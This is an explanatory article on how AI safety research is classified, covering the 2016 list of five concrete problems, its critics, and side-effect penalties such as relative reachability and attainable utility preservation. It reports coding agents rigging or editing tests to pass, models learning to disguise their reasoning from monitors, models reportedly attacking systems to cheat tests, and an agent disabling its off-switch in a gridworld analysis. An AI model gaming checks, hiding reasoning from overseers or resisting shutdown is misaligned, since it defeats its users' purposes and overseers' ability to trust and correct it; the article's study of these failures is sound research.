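# Safety research taxonomies organized by intervention rather than by threat

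## What it means to sort safety research by what it does

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing harm. It includes mathematical proofs about a controller, searches for hidden behaviour in a chatbot and better security for the servers that hold a model. Since 2016 researchers have published several taxonomies of this work. A threat-based taxonomy sorts it by the harm or scenario it should prevent, such as misuse or loss of control. An intervention-based taxonomy sorts it by what it does to make a system or its surroundings safer. The main taxonomies that can arguably be called intervention-based are a 2016 list of five concrete problems, a 2018 division by the laboratory DeepMind into specification, robustness and assurance, a four-part division from 2021, and the Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities. The Consensus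 had three areas when it appeared in 2025, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) expanded these to four.

All of these taxonomies still concern harm, because harm defines the field, but that shared purpose doesn't determine how to divide the research. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) finds that researchers almost everywhere describe AI safety as preventing or reducing harm from AI. It divides the research into non-empirical study of harms, empirical study of how current systems behave, and empirical work on preventing harm from them. None of these categories is defined by a catastrophe.

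### Models, rewards and faults

Most current AI systems are built around a model, a program whose behaviour comes almost entirely from numerical parameters called weights rather than from hand-written rules. Training adjusts those weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from huge quantities of text, images or other data. Post-training then refines it for particular uses. The developer later deploys the model to real users, usually inside a larger system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines the model GPT-5 with a chat window, web access and other software. Some safety work changes the weights, while other work changes only the filters and permissions around them.

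Post-training often uses reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a reward function scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Let R(y) be the reward for an output y and U(y) be its value to the designer. Training raises the average of R, but it raises U only to the extent that the two agree, because the designer's wishes affect training only through R. In programming tasks, R can be computed automatically, for instance as 1 if a program passes its tests and 0 if it fails.

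Threats, faults and interventions are easy to confuse. A threat is a harm, or a route to one, that people fear. A fault is a defect in how somebody made or set up the system, such as a gap between R and U. An intervention is something people do about a threat or a fault. If a bridge might collapse because of a bad weld, the collapse is the threat, the weld is the fault, and inspecting or replacing the weld is an intervention.

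### Three sorting rules

A taxonomy can sort by harm. Bengio and colleagues divide risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks (harms that follow from widespread use of AI across society). In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's plan under four areas of risk: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks.

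A taxonomy can also sort problems by where in a system's development the fault arises. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), the source of the five problems, categorises them "according to where in the process things went wrong". The designer may have written the wrong objective, may have a sound objective that takes too many resources to evaluate often, or may have a sound objective but still get bad behaviour from the learning process.

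A taxonomy can also sort research by the action that researchers take. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to doing this. Its four areas are withstanding hazards, identifying hazards, steering systems and reducing deployment hazards.

Schemes that seem intervention-based often use the second rule, or mix it with the third. The 2016 list groups problems by the origin of the fault, though several of its headings sound like actions ("avoiding reward hacking"). In the 2021 list, withstanding, identifying and steering are things one does to a hazard or a system, but "deployment hazards" names a place where hazards are found. Threat-based lists can mix the rules too. Shah and colleagues used the third rule when they drew their four areas so that the risks within each would call for similar countermeasures. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review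 of the research literature, avoids the problem by treating sources of risk and mitigation strategies separately, so that a paper can have one label for each.

### One case under all three rules

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs code with little supervision, to fix a program. The programmer supplies tests, short pieces of code that run the program and check its output. The agent fails to fix the program and instead edits the tests so that the faulty program passes.

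*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the independent AI evaluator METR, describes leading models that raised their scores by modifying tests or scoring code. Newer models still do this. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) collects cases from 2026, including METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried an exploit of this kind in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of one programming benchmark.

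When research is sorted by harm, the same edit can fall into several categories. Bengio and colleagues would call it a malfunction, since the system did not operate as its user intended. For Shah and colleagues, the category depends on what the agent knew and what its user wanted. The edit is misalignment if the agent knowingly went against the developer's intent, a mistake if it did not understand the consequences, and misuse if a contractor told it to rig the tests to defraud a client. Evidence about what agents "know" is hard to interpret. Rogero cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which 72% of such episodes came with an explicit written rationale, often one that presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving, though Shah and colleagues define knowing so broadly that most of these would probably count as misalignment anyway. The label also depends on how serious the behaviour is.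 Rogero reports that in July 2026 OpenAI models carried out cyberattacks on the model repository Hugging Face and several other victims, apparently to cheat on tests. A threat-based scheme would be unlikely to put those attacks in the same category as a broken spreadsheet macro, though the underlying fault may be much the same.

Sorting by fault can place one failure under two headings, even when the gap between R and U is easy to state. If training rewarded the agent whenever the tests passed, a rigged test suite would give R = 1 while U = 0. Amodei and colleagues would call this reward hacking, which means earning high reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose, and would trace it to a wrong objective. But the designer may know what a good program is and use tests only because reading every program by hand takes too long. The failure then also fits their heading of scalable oversight,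 which means supervising a system on work that is too time-consuming or too hard for people to judge directly. The US standards agency NIST covers a similar pair of faults in a single requirement for evaluations, that scoring must capture the evaluator's intent and resist gaming.

Timing is a further difficulty, because the agent in the example is at work for a user and no reward function need be running. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, therefore separate reward hacking during training from "deployment-time specification gaming", in which a finished model exploits flaws in its task. They compared four openly available models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. All four exploited their tasks more often after the training, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average relative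 increase was 301% in coding settings and 43% elsewhere. This is good evidence that training raises the rate, but Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not tell whether the models had gamed their rewards during training or had practised honestly and still generalised to exploiting tasks.

Sorting by action divides the one case into several lines of work. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built a clean way to compare them. They took two established programming benchmarks, LiveCodeBench (short algorithmic problems) and SWE-bench (repairs to real multi-file software), and altered the tests to contradict the written instructions. They told agents to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, so any pass had to come from a shortcut. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected value was wrong, and 54% of those in which two tests contradicted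 each other. Some agents edited the tests. Others left the tests untouched and wrote programs that recognised the test inputs, or redefined equality so that every comparison came out true. Zhong and colleagues then tried five remedies.

| Intervention | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | Steers the agent | On contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% to 1%; that of o3, another OpenAI model, fell from over 85% to 33% |
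| Option to stop and call for a human | Steers the agent and alerts a person | On contradictory SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 fell from 54% to 9% and o3 from 49% to 12%; Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less |
| Read-only tests | Blocks the edit | Ended test editing but left the other tricks available |
| Hidden tests | Removes the target | Cheating fell to near zero; performance on ordinary tasks also fell |
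| AI monitor | Detects the cheating | Caught 86–89% of attempts on LiveCodeBench tasks and 42–65% on SWE-bench tasks |

These figures are for 2025 models, and a remedy that worked on one company's models sometimes did little for another's. Still, they show that agents cheating on tests is a single problem with at least three kinds of remedy. One of these, detection, can itself be done in several ways. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark by Jonathan Gabor, Jayson Lynch and Jonathan Rosenfeld, compares three: extra tests hidden from the agent, a second model acting as judge, and a simple check for edited test files. The judge did very well on unambiguous cases, while the extra tests added little.

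The third rule has its own hard cases. Making a file read-only changes the agent's surroundings but not the agent, so it doesn't fit well under robustness, which Hendrycks and colleagues define as creating resilient models. A monitor counts as detection while it reports to a person, but it becomes a way of steering once a developer feeds its verdicts into the reward. This change matters in practice. Rogero reports that models trained this way can learn to disguise their written reasoning and keep cheating.

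### One intervention, several threats

A single intervention can also address several threats. Shah and colleagues recommend monitoring and access controls against both misuse, where the adversary is a human user, and misalignment, where the adversary is the model. Hendrycks and colleagues describe anomaly detection as a way both to warn operators of hazards and to flag malicious use. A laboratory that organised its teams strictly by threat would have to build such tools twice, or have one team build them and share them with the other.

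Sometimes an intervention helps against one threat and makes another worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for aligning AI with human goals plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, because an aligned system can also serve a malicious person's goals. They think alignment methods without this drawback are possible in principle, and they look to robustness, control methods and especially governance to limit the damage. The best reason to keep a threat-based list beside an intervention-based one is that a list of actions alone would not reveal such a conflict.

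### Four tests for a taxonomy

As the test-editing case showed, it can be hard to assign a piece of work to just one place under any of the three rules. Shah and colleagues concede that their areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive" and advise combining countermeasures where areas overlap. That is sensible for planning but works poorly for counting papers or money, because a project that falls in two areas is counted twice.

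An important topic may be missing from a taxonomy because of an oversight or a declared limit on its scope. Amodei and colleagues, for example, cover only accidents and say that they support work on privacy, security and fairness but don't cover it, so their list isn't meant to map the whole field.

The meanings of the categories vary between documents. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) found in *Singapore Consensus* that researchers use "a variety of non-equivalent definitions and classification schemes". Their glossary defines alignment as the activity of creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values. Bengio and colleagues treat it as a property, a model's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions. Shah and colleagues treat misalignment as a category of threat. The same project could therefore count as "alignment" in one of these documents but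 not in another.

It is hard to tell from the names of research areas whether researchers, laboratories or funders use the categories. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, treat the five problems of 2016 as the agenda from which AI alignment, AI control and interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) emerged, though none of those three is a heading in the list. To find safety and ethics papers, they searched 102,329 conference publications for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to filter the matches. Any such count depends on the words authors choose, so it can miss an old idea that has a new name.

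For that reason, a category counts as durable if it still groups active research under the same idea, whatever its current name. It has dissolved if its name fell out of use because researchers absorbed its problems into other lines of work, renamed them separately under other headings, or abandoned them. Amodei and colleagues used two names for one of their five categories, "scalable supervision" in the abstract and "scalable oversight" in the body of the paper, and Shah and colleagues now call it "amplified oversight". A search for the oldest phrase would wrongly suggest that the work had stopped.

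## The 2016 list of five concrete problems

Before 2016, there were two kinds of writing about how AI could go wrong. Writers from outside machine learning, such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, warned about future systems more intelligent than people. Machine-learning researchers wrote about the failures of existing systems, but in scattered papers that were often specific to one application. In an interview with Conn (2016, *Transcript*), Dario Amodei, who had just moved from Google Brain to OpenAI, described a "middle space" between the two. He and five colleagues tried to fill it with the list of five problems they released in June 2016. The six worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley.

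### From speculation to experiment

Amodei and colleagues thought that people could discuss accidents productively without imagining a superintelligent machine with a badly chosen goal, though they didn't deny that such a machine could be dangerous. They thought that relying on these scenarios led to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". Co-author Chris Olah wrote in the announcement on Google's research blog, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (Olah, 2016), that the five problems were minor at the time but would become important in future systems.

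Amodei explained the method a year later in another interview, *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017). He said that researchers studying an abstract or future topic should look for something conceptually similar that they can test now, then update their techniques as systems grow more powerful. He had encountered one such problem in speech recognition, where a network trained on 10,000 hours of American speech could transcribe Americans perfectly but do terribly with a British or Indian accent.

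The paper therefore proposes experiments for each problem. To study side effects, researchers could have an agent do a simple job, such as moving a block, in a toy environment with vases in its way. The vases would be in new places each time, so the agent would have to learn to avoid breaking things in general. To study unfamiliar inputs, they could train a speech system on standard recordings and check whether its confidence matches its accuracy on noisy or accented ones.

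The list also had a diplomatic purpose, because many people did not take safety seriously at the time. Amodei and Olah later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, and in a conversation Anthropic recorded among its co-founders, one calls the paper "almost a kind of political project". The aim was to collect problems that researchers would accept as reasonable, many of them already in the literature, and to have credible people from several institutions sign the result. The speaker had talked to about 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support.

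"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" seems to have been well received. In the interview Conn published, Amodei told the risk researcher Seth Baum that the reaction was better than expected, and that even Oren Etzioni, a vocal critic of long-term worries about AI, had praised the paper in the press. Amodei nevertheless thinks that the choice of problems "hasn't held up that well". These judgements are compatible, because researchers could agree that all five problems deserved study without agreeing that they were the most important or that they divided the field well.

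### What counts as an accident

All five problems concern accidents, which Amodei and colleagues define in more than one way. They first define an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge when the makers of a machine-learning system specify the wrong objective function, are careless about the learning process or make another machine-learning implementation error. An objective function is the quantity that training is meant to maximise or minimise, such as the reward in reinforcement learning. They later define an accident as any situation in which a designer had a task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system "designed and deployed for that task produced harmful and unexpected results".

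The second definition is much wider. Suppose a hospital connects an accurate diagnostic program to the wrong patients' records. The results are harmful and unexpected, so the second definition covers them. The first probably doesn't, because nobody made a mistake in machine learning.

An accident is something the designer did not intend, which excludes deliberate harm. Amodei and colleagues list privacy, security, fairness, abuse, transparency and policy (including the economic effects of AI) among the areas they leave to others. They distinguish security from abuse by who controls the system. A criminal who fools somebody else's face-recognition program creates a security problem, while a criminal who trains an automated hacker commits abuse, which later schemes call misuse.

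Transparency, which here means understanding what complicated systems are doing, is unusual on that list because it could help with all five problems. It has no obvious place in a scheme that sorts problems by the origin of the fault, because a lack of transparency makes faults hard to find but doesn't usually cause them.

Accidents are also hard to separate from fairness problems, as one of Amodei's own examples shows. In both interviews, he illustrates the fifth problem, distributional shift, with Google's photo software, which had labelled a Black person as a gorilla. The software had been trained mostly on photographs of white people, so this face was unlike those it had learned from, and it gave no warning that its label might be wrong. This is an accident under either definition, but it is also a case of a system treating people differently by race, which the paper puts under fairness.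 Amodei and colleagues acknowledge that many of the topics they left out overlap with accidents.

### The office-cleaning robot

The paper sorts problems by where in the process things went wrong, and applies this rule to an imaginary robot that cleans an office. As before, R is the reward the designer wrote down and U is the value of the robot's behaviour to the designer.

In the first group of problems, R itself is wrong. The behaviour that earns the most R does badly on U, "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data", so further training can't help. This can happen in two ways, the first of which is a negative side effect. Suppose the robot is rewarded for moving a box across a room, and a vase stands in the way. R doesn't depend on the vase, so the robot takes the quicker, direct route and knocks the vase over. The designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but the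 robot might also short out a socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list everything it should leave alone.

The other way is reward hacking, in which the robot collects its reward without doing the job the designer had in mind. If it earns its reward for seeing no mess, it can switch off its cameras or cover the mess with something opaque. If it earns a reward for each mess it cleans up, it can make new ones. Reward hacking differs from a side effect, in which the robot does the job but damages something else in the process.

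The second group contains only scalable oversight. Here the designer knows U, or can find it out, but doing so often is impractical. The designer might want an office that would please its user after a few hours of detailed inspection. Nobody will inspect an office for hours after every training run, so the robot has to learn from signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. The robot also has to decide what to throw away. It should bin a sweet wrapper and keep a phone. It could always get this right by asking everyone in the office about every object, but nobody would buy a robot that did that. If it asks only occasionally, it has to extrapolate from a few answers. In the interview with Baum that Conn published, Amodei gave the example of a concert ticket, which is rubbish if the concert was yesterday and valuable if it is tomorrow.

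In the third group, the reward function R is correct and the robot would behave well if it had perfect beliefs about the world, but its beliefs are imperfect because it is still learning or learned from the wrong examples. Safe exploration is the problem of preventing a robot from causing harm while it experiments. A robot trying out ways to mop may push a wet mop into an electrical outlet, and even if its reward function penalises the result heavily, the robot learns this only by doing it. Robustness to distributional shift concerns a robot that trains in one place and then works in another. After learning on factory floors, it may use harsh chemicals in an office or try to wash an office pet with soap, without showing any doubt.

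Amodei and colleagues expected these problems to grow as reinforcement learning spread, as agents and their surroundings became more complex, and as systems acted with less supervision. A person can reject a bad recommendation from a program, but may not get the chance to reject a bad action when the program runs an industrial process itself.

### How well the rule sorts

All five headings can apply to the broken vase, depending on why the robot broke it. If R covered only the box, the breakage is a side effect. If the robot was rewarded for each mess it cleaned up and broke the vase to create one, it is reward hacking. If the supervisor would have objected but only ever checked for visible dirt, it is a failure of oversight. If the robot was trying an unfamiliar route to see where it led, the problem is safe exploration, and if it had trained in a factory where nothing was fragile, the problem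 is distributional shift.

The harm alone doesn't determine the category, which confirms that the list is not threat-based. To classify the accident, an investigator would need to know what reward the designer wrote, how much feedback the robot received and what it encountered in training. The effort is worthwhile when different answers call for different repairs. Training in a wider range of rooms might stop the factory-trained robot from breaking the vase, but it wouldn't fix a reward that ignores vases.

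The rule works less well when one fault leads to another. Amodei and colleagues write that limited oversight makes side effects and reward hacking worse. An inspector who spent hours in the office would notice the broken vase and the dirt under the rug, but a quick check for visible dirt would miss both. As with the coding agent's tests, the quick check becomes a wrong objective, so a problem in the second group leads to one in the first. Amodei and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they count scalable supervision among the problems of a wrong objective "to a lesser extent". By the time of his interview with Wiblin, Amodei was using only two groups, one for wrong objectives and one for failures of learning, and had put scalable supervision in the first.

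Oversight also overlaps with exploration. One way to keep a learning robot from doing something dangerous is to have a person approve its riskier experiments. But the robot may need to try too many things, or act too quickly, for anyone to keep up, and the designer then faces the problem of limited oversight again.

The paper defines the third group in two ways, and neither definition fits both of the group's problems equally well. The abstract describes undesirable behaviour "during the learning process", which fits unsafe exploration well but distributional shift badly, because a shift usually causes harm after training has ended. The body of the paper describes bad decisions that result from insufficient or poorly chosen data or from a model that is too simple. This fits distributional shift well but exploration less well, since an agent that learns by acting must sometimes act before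 it has the data.

The list does not sort by intervention either, although its headings sound like tasks. One heading can cover different kinds of remedy. Those for reward hacking include traps that reveal a cheating agent, caps on the reward, and a sandbox that keeps the agent away from its reward signal. Later schemes would class these as detection, steering and containment, respectively. Asking a person for help appears under scalable oversight, safe exploration and distributional shift, whereas a taxonomy of interventions would put it in one place.

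### Two other agendas of the time

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, had set out a much broader programme, which first appeared in 2015 and accompanied an open letter with more than 8,000 signatures. It includes labour markets, liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and privacy. Its section on computer science has four areas, each matched to a way in which a system can fail:

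- verification, or proving that the system meets its formal requirements;
- validity, or making sure that a system that meets them doesn't still behave badly;
- security against deliberate manipulation;
- control, which lets people correct a system that is already running.

Faults and actions correspond more closely here than in the 2016 list, partly because the areas are so broad. Russell and colleagues explain validity using a mathematical guarantee of the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". A system with such a proof can still do harm if φ is false or if ψ is not what people wanted. Their example of a bad ψ is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, which keeps emptying its container and cleaning up the same dirt. In the 2016 list this is reward hacking, while a false φ is close to distributional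 shift. Russell and colleagues put both under validity, but Amodei and colleagues put them in different groups because the objective is wrong in reward hacking and may be good in distributional shift.

The other agenda came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that had worked mainly on the theory of very advanced AI. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) proposes eight research topics built around two goals. These are value specification, which means making it easier to state what people want as an objective function, and error tolerance, which means limiting the damage when the stated objective is somewhat wrong. Sorting by these goals comes closer to sorting by intervention, though Taylor and colleagues say the line between them can be blurry, because protection from programmers' mistakes is itself one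 of the things people want. In its announcement, *New paper* (2016), MIRI also sorted the topics by whether they make a system safer by reducing its autonomy.

MIRI also published a rough chart that matches its topics to the five concrete problems. The chart places reward hacking under high reliability and the other four under error tolerance, whereas the 2016 list groups reward hacking with side effects. Both arrangements are defensible. Side effects and reward hacking both come from a faulty objective, but limiting a system's overall impact would reduce side effects even if nobody corrected the objective.

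The definitions of individual problems also shift. Amodei and colleagues define scalable oversight by the resources that feedback requires. Taylor and colleagues are more concerned with oversight that fails even when feedback requires few resources, because the system is complex and may be deceptive. In their example, a system assigned to write a novel copies an existing one and rewords it enough to defeat a text search. A human judge far more intelligent than the system may still miss the plagiarism, since some bad actions are easier to commit than to detect. Researchers now use "scalable oversight" for both problems.

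Researchers at the time treated the agendas as complementary. Taylor and colleagues called the 2016 list valuable and described their own topics as broader and less well explored, and Mallah (2017) borrowed heavily from all three documents in a survey.

### The objection from deployed systems

The office robot example includes no employer, owner's manual or colleagues who are supposed to watch the robot. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) argue that real accidents often depend on such factors. They take three of the five headings, find real cases that seem to fit each one and ask whether the heading captures what went wrong.

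Their main case for safe exploration is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. Uber was running experimental cars on public roads to collect data for its software, which amounts to exploration that puts other people's lives at risk. The software failed to identify the woman, who was crossing outside a crosswalk. An operator sat in the car to deal with such failures but was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review operators' behavior but rarely did.

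The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, gave the probable cause of Uber's Tempe crash as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system. It named the company's poor risk assessment and ineffective oversight of its operators as contributing factors, and in a letter about the same investigation it listed safety culture as a safety issue. Raji and Dobbe are therefore not quite right to report that investigators declared the official cause to be Uber's "inadequate safety culture", but most of the argument stands because the official findings still centre on people and their employer. The case also adds inattention to the 2016 paper's account of why human checks on exploration can fail. For most of the trip, at least, the supervisor in Tempe did not face too many decisions or decisions that came too fast, but had stopped watching.

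Raji and Dobbe illustrate scalable oversight with an IBM Watson system meant to advise on cancer treatment, on which a Texas hospital spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law prevented the system from using patient records, so it relied on official guidelines and published studies. Regulators then approved a new drug based on results from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines, but four cases were not enough to change Watson's recommendations. Raji and Dobbe conclude that some tasks may not suit machine learning at all. None of the five headings leads naturally to that conclusion, because each is about how to make a system work safely, on the assumption that it will be built.

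Under side effects, they discuss a Netflix contest to improve film recommendations that exposed private viewing records and led to a lawsuit. They also include harms that occur before a model makes any decision, such as poor pay for the people who label training data.

The Netflix case falls outside the list's scope, because a company that knowingly trades its customers' privacy for accuracy has not had an accident, and Amodei and colleagues had said that they were leaving privacy to others. The case is therefore more an argument for a broader field than evidence that the list sorts accidents badly. The Uber case clearly was an accident, but several things had to fail together. If the software had recognised the pedestrian in time, the operator's distraction might not have mattered, and the list is meant for researchers who work on the software. Amodei and colleagues add that good methods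 against side effects would not replace extensive testing or careful thought about how each deployed system might fail. Raji and Dobbe accept that the existing vocabulary "captures a range of the encountered issues".

The abstraction also lets the headings apply more widely. Amodei told Wiblin that the paper is about what can go wrong conceptually, however powerful the system is, so one heading can cover a video-game agent, a household robot and a future AI far more capable than either. A heading about managing test drivers would be harder to apply to other systems.

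This reply works only if "accident" is defined narrowly. On the wider definition, which covers systems as people design and deploy them, the Tempe crash is an accident whose official probable cause fits none of the five headings. The rule classifies problems by where in the process things went wrong, but that process includes only choosing an objective, supplying feedback and learning, not installing a system, supervising its operators or maintaining it. Even the narrow definition mentions other implementation errors, yet an ordinary bug in a car's braking code would fit none of the headings either. Raji and Dobbe are right that engineering practice is missing from the list, and adding it would have required a sixth category.

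The dispute has continued since 2016. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, directed a similar criticism at the International AI Safety Report. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues expected fruitful exchange with research on fairness, privacy and policy. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, instead describe a persistent divide between AI safety and AI ethics that increasingly affects which risks governments and companies prioritise or neglect.

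## Side effects and unsafe exploration since 2016

Two of the five problems that Amodei and colleagues listed concern damage an agent does while performing a useful task (side effects) or while learning to perform it (unsafe exploration). When they wrote the list, few researchers had worked on side effects, but safe exploration was arguably the most studied of the five and already had its own review articles.

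### Penalising change and influence

A designer who can't list everything an agent should leave undisturbed can try to penalise change in general. The simplest way is to subtract from the reward a multiple of d(sᵢ, s₀), the distance between the current state of the world, sᵢ, and the agent's starting state, s₀. But the agent then loses reward for any change, whoever caused it, so it has a reason to stop people from moving the furniture. The penalty also depends on how the designer describes the world. A spinning fan counts as constantly changing if the state includes the angle of its blades, but not if the state records only that the fan is on.

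The penalty could instead compare the future under the agent's own policy (its rule for choosing actions) with the future under a passive policy, such as standing still. The agent would then not be penalized for changes that would have happened anyway. But it is hard to define a passive policy, since a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box may drop it. Amodei and colleagues suggest comparing the agent with a policy known to be safe but inefficient, which helps only if the designer already has such a policy.

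They also consider penalising influence, so that a robot wouldn't carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics even if it had no plan to pour it. One measure of influence is empowerment, the capacity of the information channel from the agent's actions A to the later state S′:

empowerment = max I(A; S′)

Here I is mutual information, the amount of information one variable gives about another, and the maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. The later state can't contain more information about the actions than the actions themselves do. A button that the agent can press or leave alone therefore counts for at most log₂ 2 = 1 bit, even if pressing it cuts off the electricity to a million houses. If somebody writes down the agent's every move, the agent has maximum empowerment, because the notes record all its actions. A penalty on empowerment could even lead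 the agent to smash a vase now to remove the option of smashing it later.

Amodei and colleagues also suggested learning the penalty for side effects. A painting robot and a cleaning robot have different jobs, but both should avoid knocking over furniture, so training on many tasks might isolate what the tasks have in common. The best-known work of the next few years used penalties defined by people instead.

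### Relative reachability

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) splits a side-effect penalty into two design choices, a baseline state b and a measure d of how far the state s that the agent has produced deviates from b. The agent's total reward is r − β · d(s; b), where r is the reward for the task and β sets how heavily deviation is penalized. A ban on irreversible change would stop a cooking robot from breaking eggs for an omelette. With a suitable β, the robot breaks the eggs because the omelette earns a large reward, but it walks around a vase that it could smash to save a few steps.

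Earlier methods for safe exploration often required that the agent be able to get back to where it started. Let ρ(x, y) be 1 if the agent can get from state x to state y, and 0 if it can't. The measure 1 − ρ(s, b) jumps to its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so an agent that has broken one vase pays nothing more for breaking another 99. Relative reachability counts how many states the agent has put out of reach:

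d(s; b) = (1/N) Σ max(ρ(b, y) − ρ(s, y), 0)

The sum runs over all N states y of the environment. Krakovna and colleagues also use a version in which ρ falls with the number of steps needed.

If a room's state depends only on whether each of two vases is intact or broken, the room has four possible states, and an agent that hasn't touched the vases can reach all of them. If it breaks one vase, it can reach only two, so d = (4 − 2)/4 = 0.5. If it breaks both, it can reach only one, so d = 0.75. The older measure gives 1 in both cases. A weakness of the newer measure is that breaking the first vase adds 0.5 to d, while breaking the second adds only 0.25. In a room with 100 vases, breaking the last few would add almost nothing.

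A penalty with a bad baseline can do more harm than no penalty. Krakovna and colleagues tested several baselines in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. When the baseline was the starting state, the relative reachability penalty led the agent to take the sushi off the belt, because eating it would be irreversible. An agent with no penalty left the sushi alone most of the time.

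In another gridworld, the agent earns its reward by lifting a vase off a belt before the vase falls and breaks. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, the vase breaks in that world, and the agent keeps being penalized for the difference. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues addressed this by adapting another group's method, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, so that the agent is penalized only once for each change. With this stepwise baseline, relative reachability avoided both failures.

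Avoiding side effects remains an unsolved problem. If a penalty is based on comparing an agent's effects with what would happen if it did nothing, an agent driving on a winding road would not be penalized for spilling coffee over the seats, because doing nothing would crash the car. Krakovna and colleagues also computed reachability between every pair of states, which they say is not tractable in anything more complex than a gridworld.

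### Attainable utility preservation

*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise baseline and measured an agent's impact by changes in its ability to achieve goals rather than to reach states. A factory robot that wrecks an expensive machine becomes worse at almost every goal that involves the machine, including the correct goal that its designer failed to write down. The designer can therefore estimate the robot's impact from its ability to achieve other goals, even randomly generated ones.

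Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total reward the agent could collect under an auxiliary reward function i if it took action a in state s and then pursued i as well as possible, with later rewards counting for slightly less. Let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The agent trains on

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

where R is the designer's reward, λ sets the strength of the penalty and the sums run over the auxiliary rewards. Suppose there are two of these, and that doing nothing leaves the agent able to collect 10 from each. Breaking a vase cuts one of them to 4 and leaves the other alone, so the fraction is 6/20, and with the default λ of 0.67 the agent loses about 0.2. Finishing the task can also be costly. If reaching the goal ends the episode, the agent can collect nothing more from any auxiliary reward, so the fraction is 1 and a task worth 1 yields only 1 − λ.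 When λ is above 1, the agent never finishes.

The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses. If it penalised only losses, an agent about to be switched off could disable the switch without penalty, because staying on makes it better at nearly everything. The basic version still failed this test because the agent could disable the switch one step later, so doing nothing now seemed to reduce its abilities only slightly. Turner and colleagues calculate a penalty of 1 in such a case. The penalty would be 1/(1 − γ) if the comparison were with being shut down, where γ is the discount applied to each later step. With their default γ of 0.996, that is 250. Their remedy is to simulate several further steps of inaction before comparing.

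These gridworlds had a few dozen states, while Wainwright and Eckersley's benchmark *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) has billions. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours, so a small disturbance can spread. Wainwright and Eckersley thought impact measures needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments like this.

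*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested attainable utility preservation in the game SafeLife. This method penalises changes in an agent's ability to earn auxiliary rewards. Agents earned reward for building or removing cells of certain colours, but the reward ignored the green patterns nearby. The side-effect score measured how far the green cells ended up from where they would have been without the agent. A single auxiliary reward, generated by a neural network trained on observations from random exploration, was enough for agents to complete the task while avoiding many side effects. For comparison, Turner and colleagues trained other agents with a penalty on distance from the starting state, the simplest approach proposed in 2016.

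| Task | Side effects with attainable utility preservation, relative to no penalty | Reward, relative to no penalty | Penalty on distance from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, static surroundings | 27.8% | Higher | Few side effects, less reward |
| Remove red cells, static surroundings | About 75% | About the same | Far fewer side effects, less reward |
| Build patterns, static surroundings with more green cells | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects, less reward |
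| Build patterns while other cells appear at random | 39% | 111% | Usually no reward at all |

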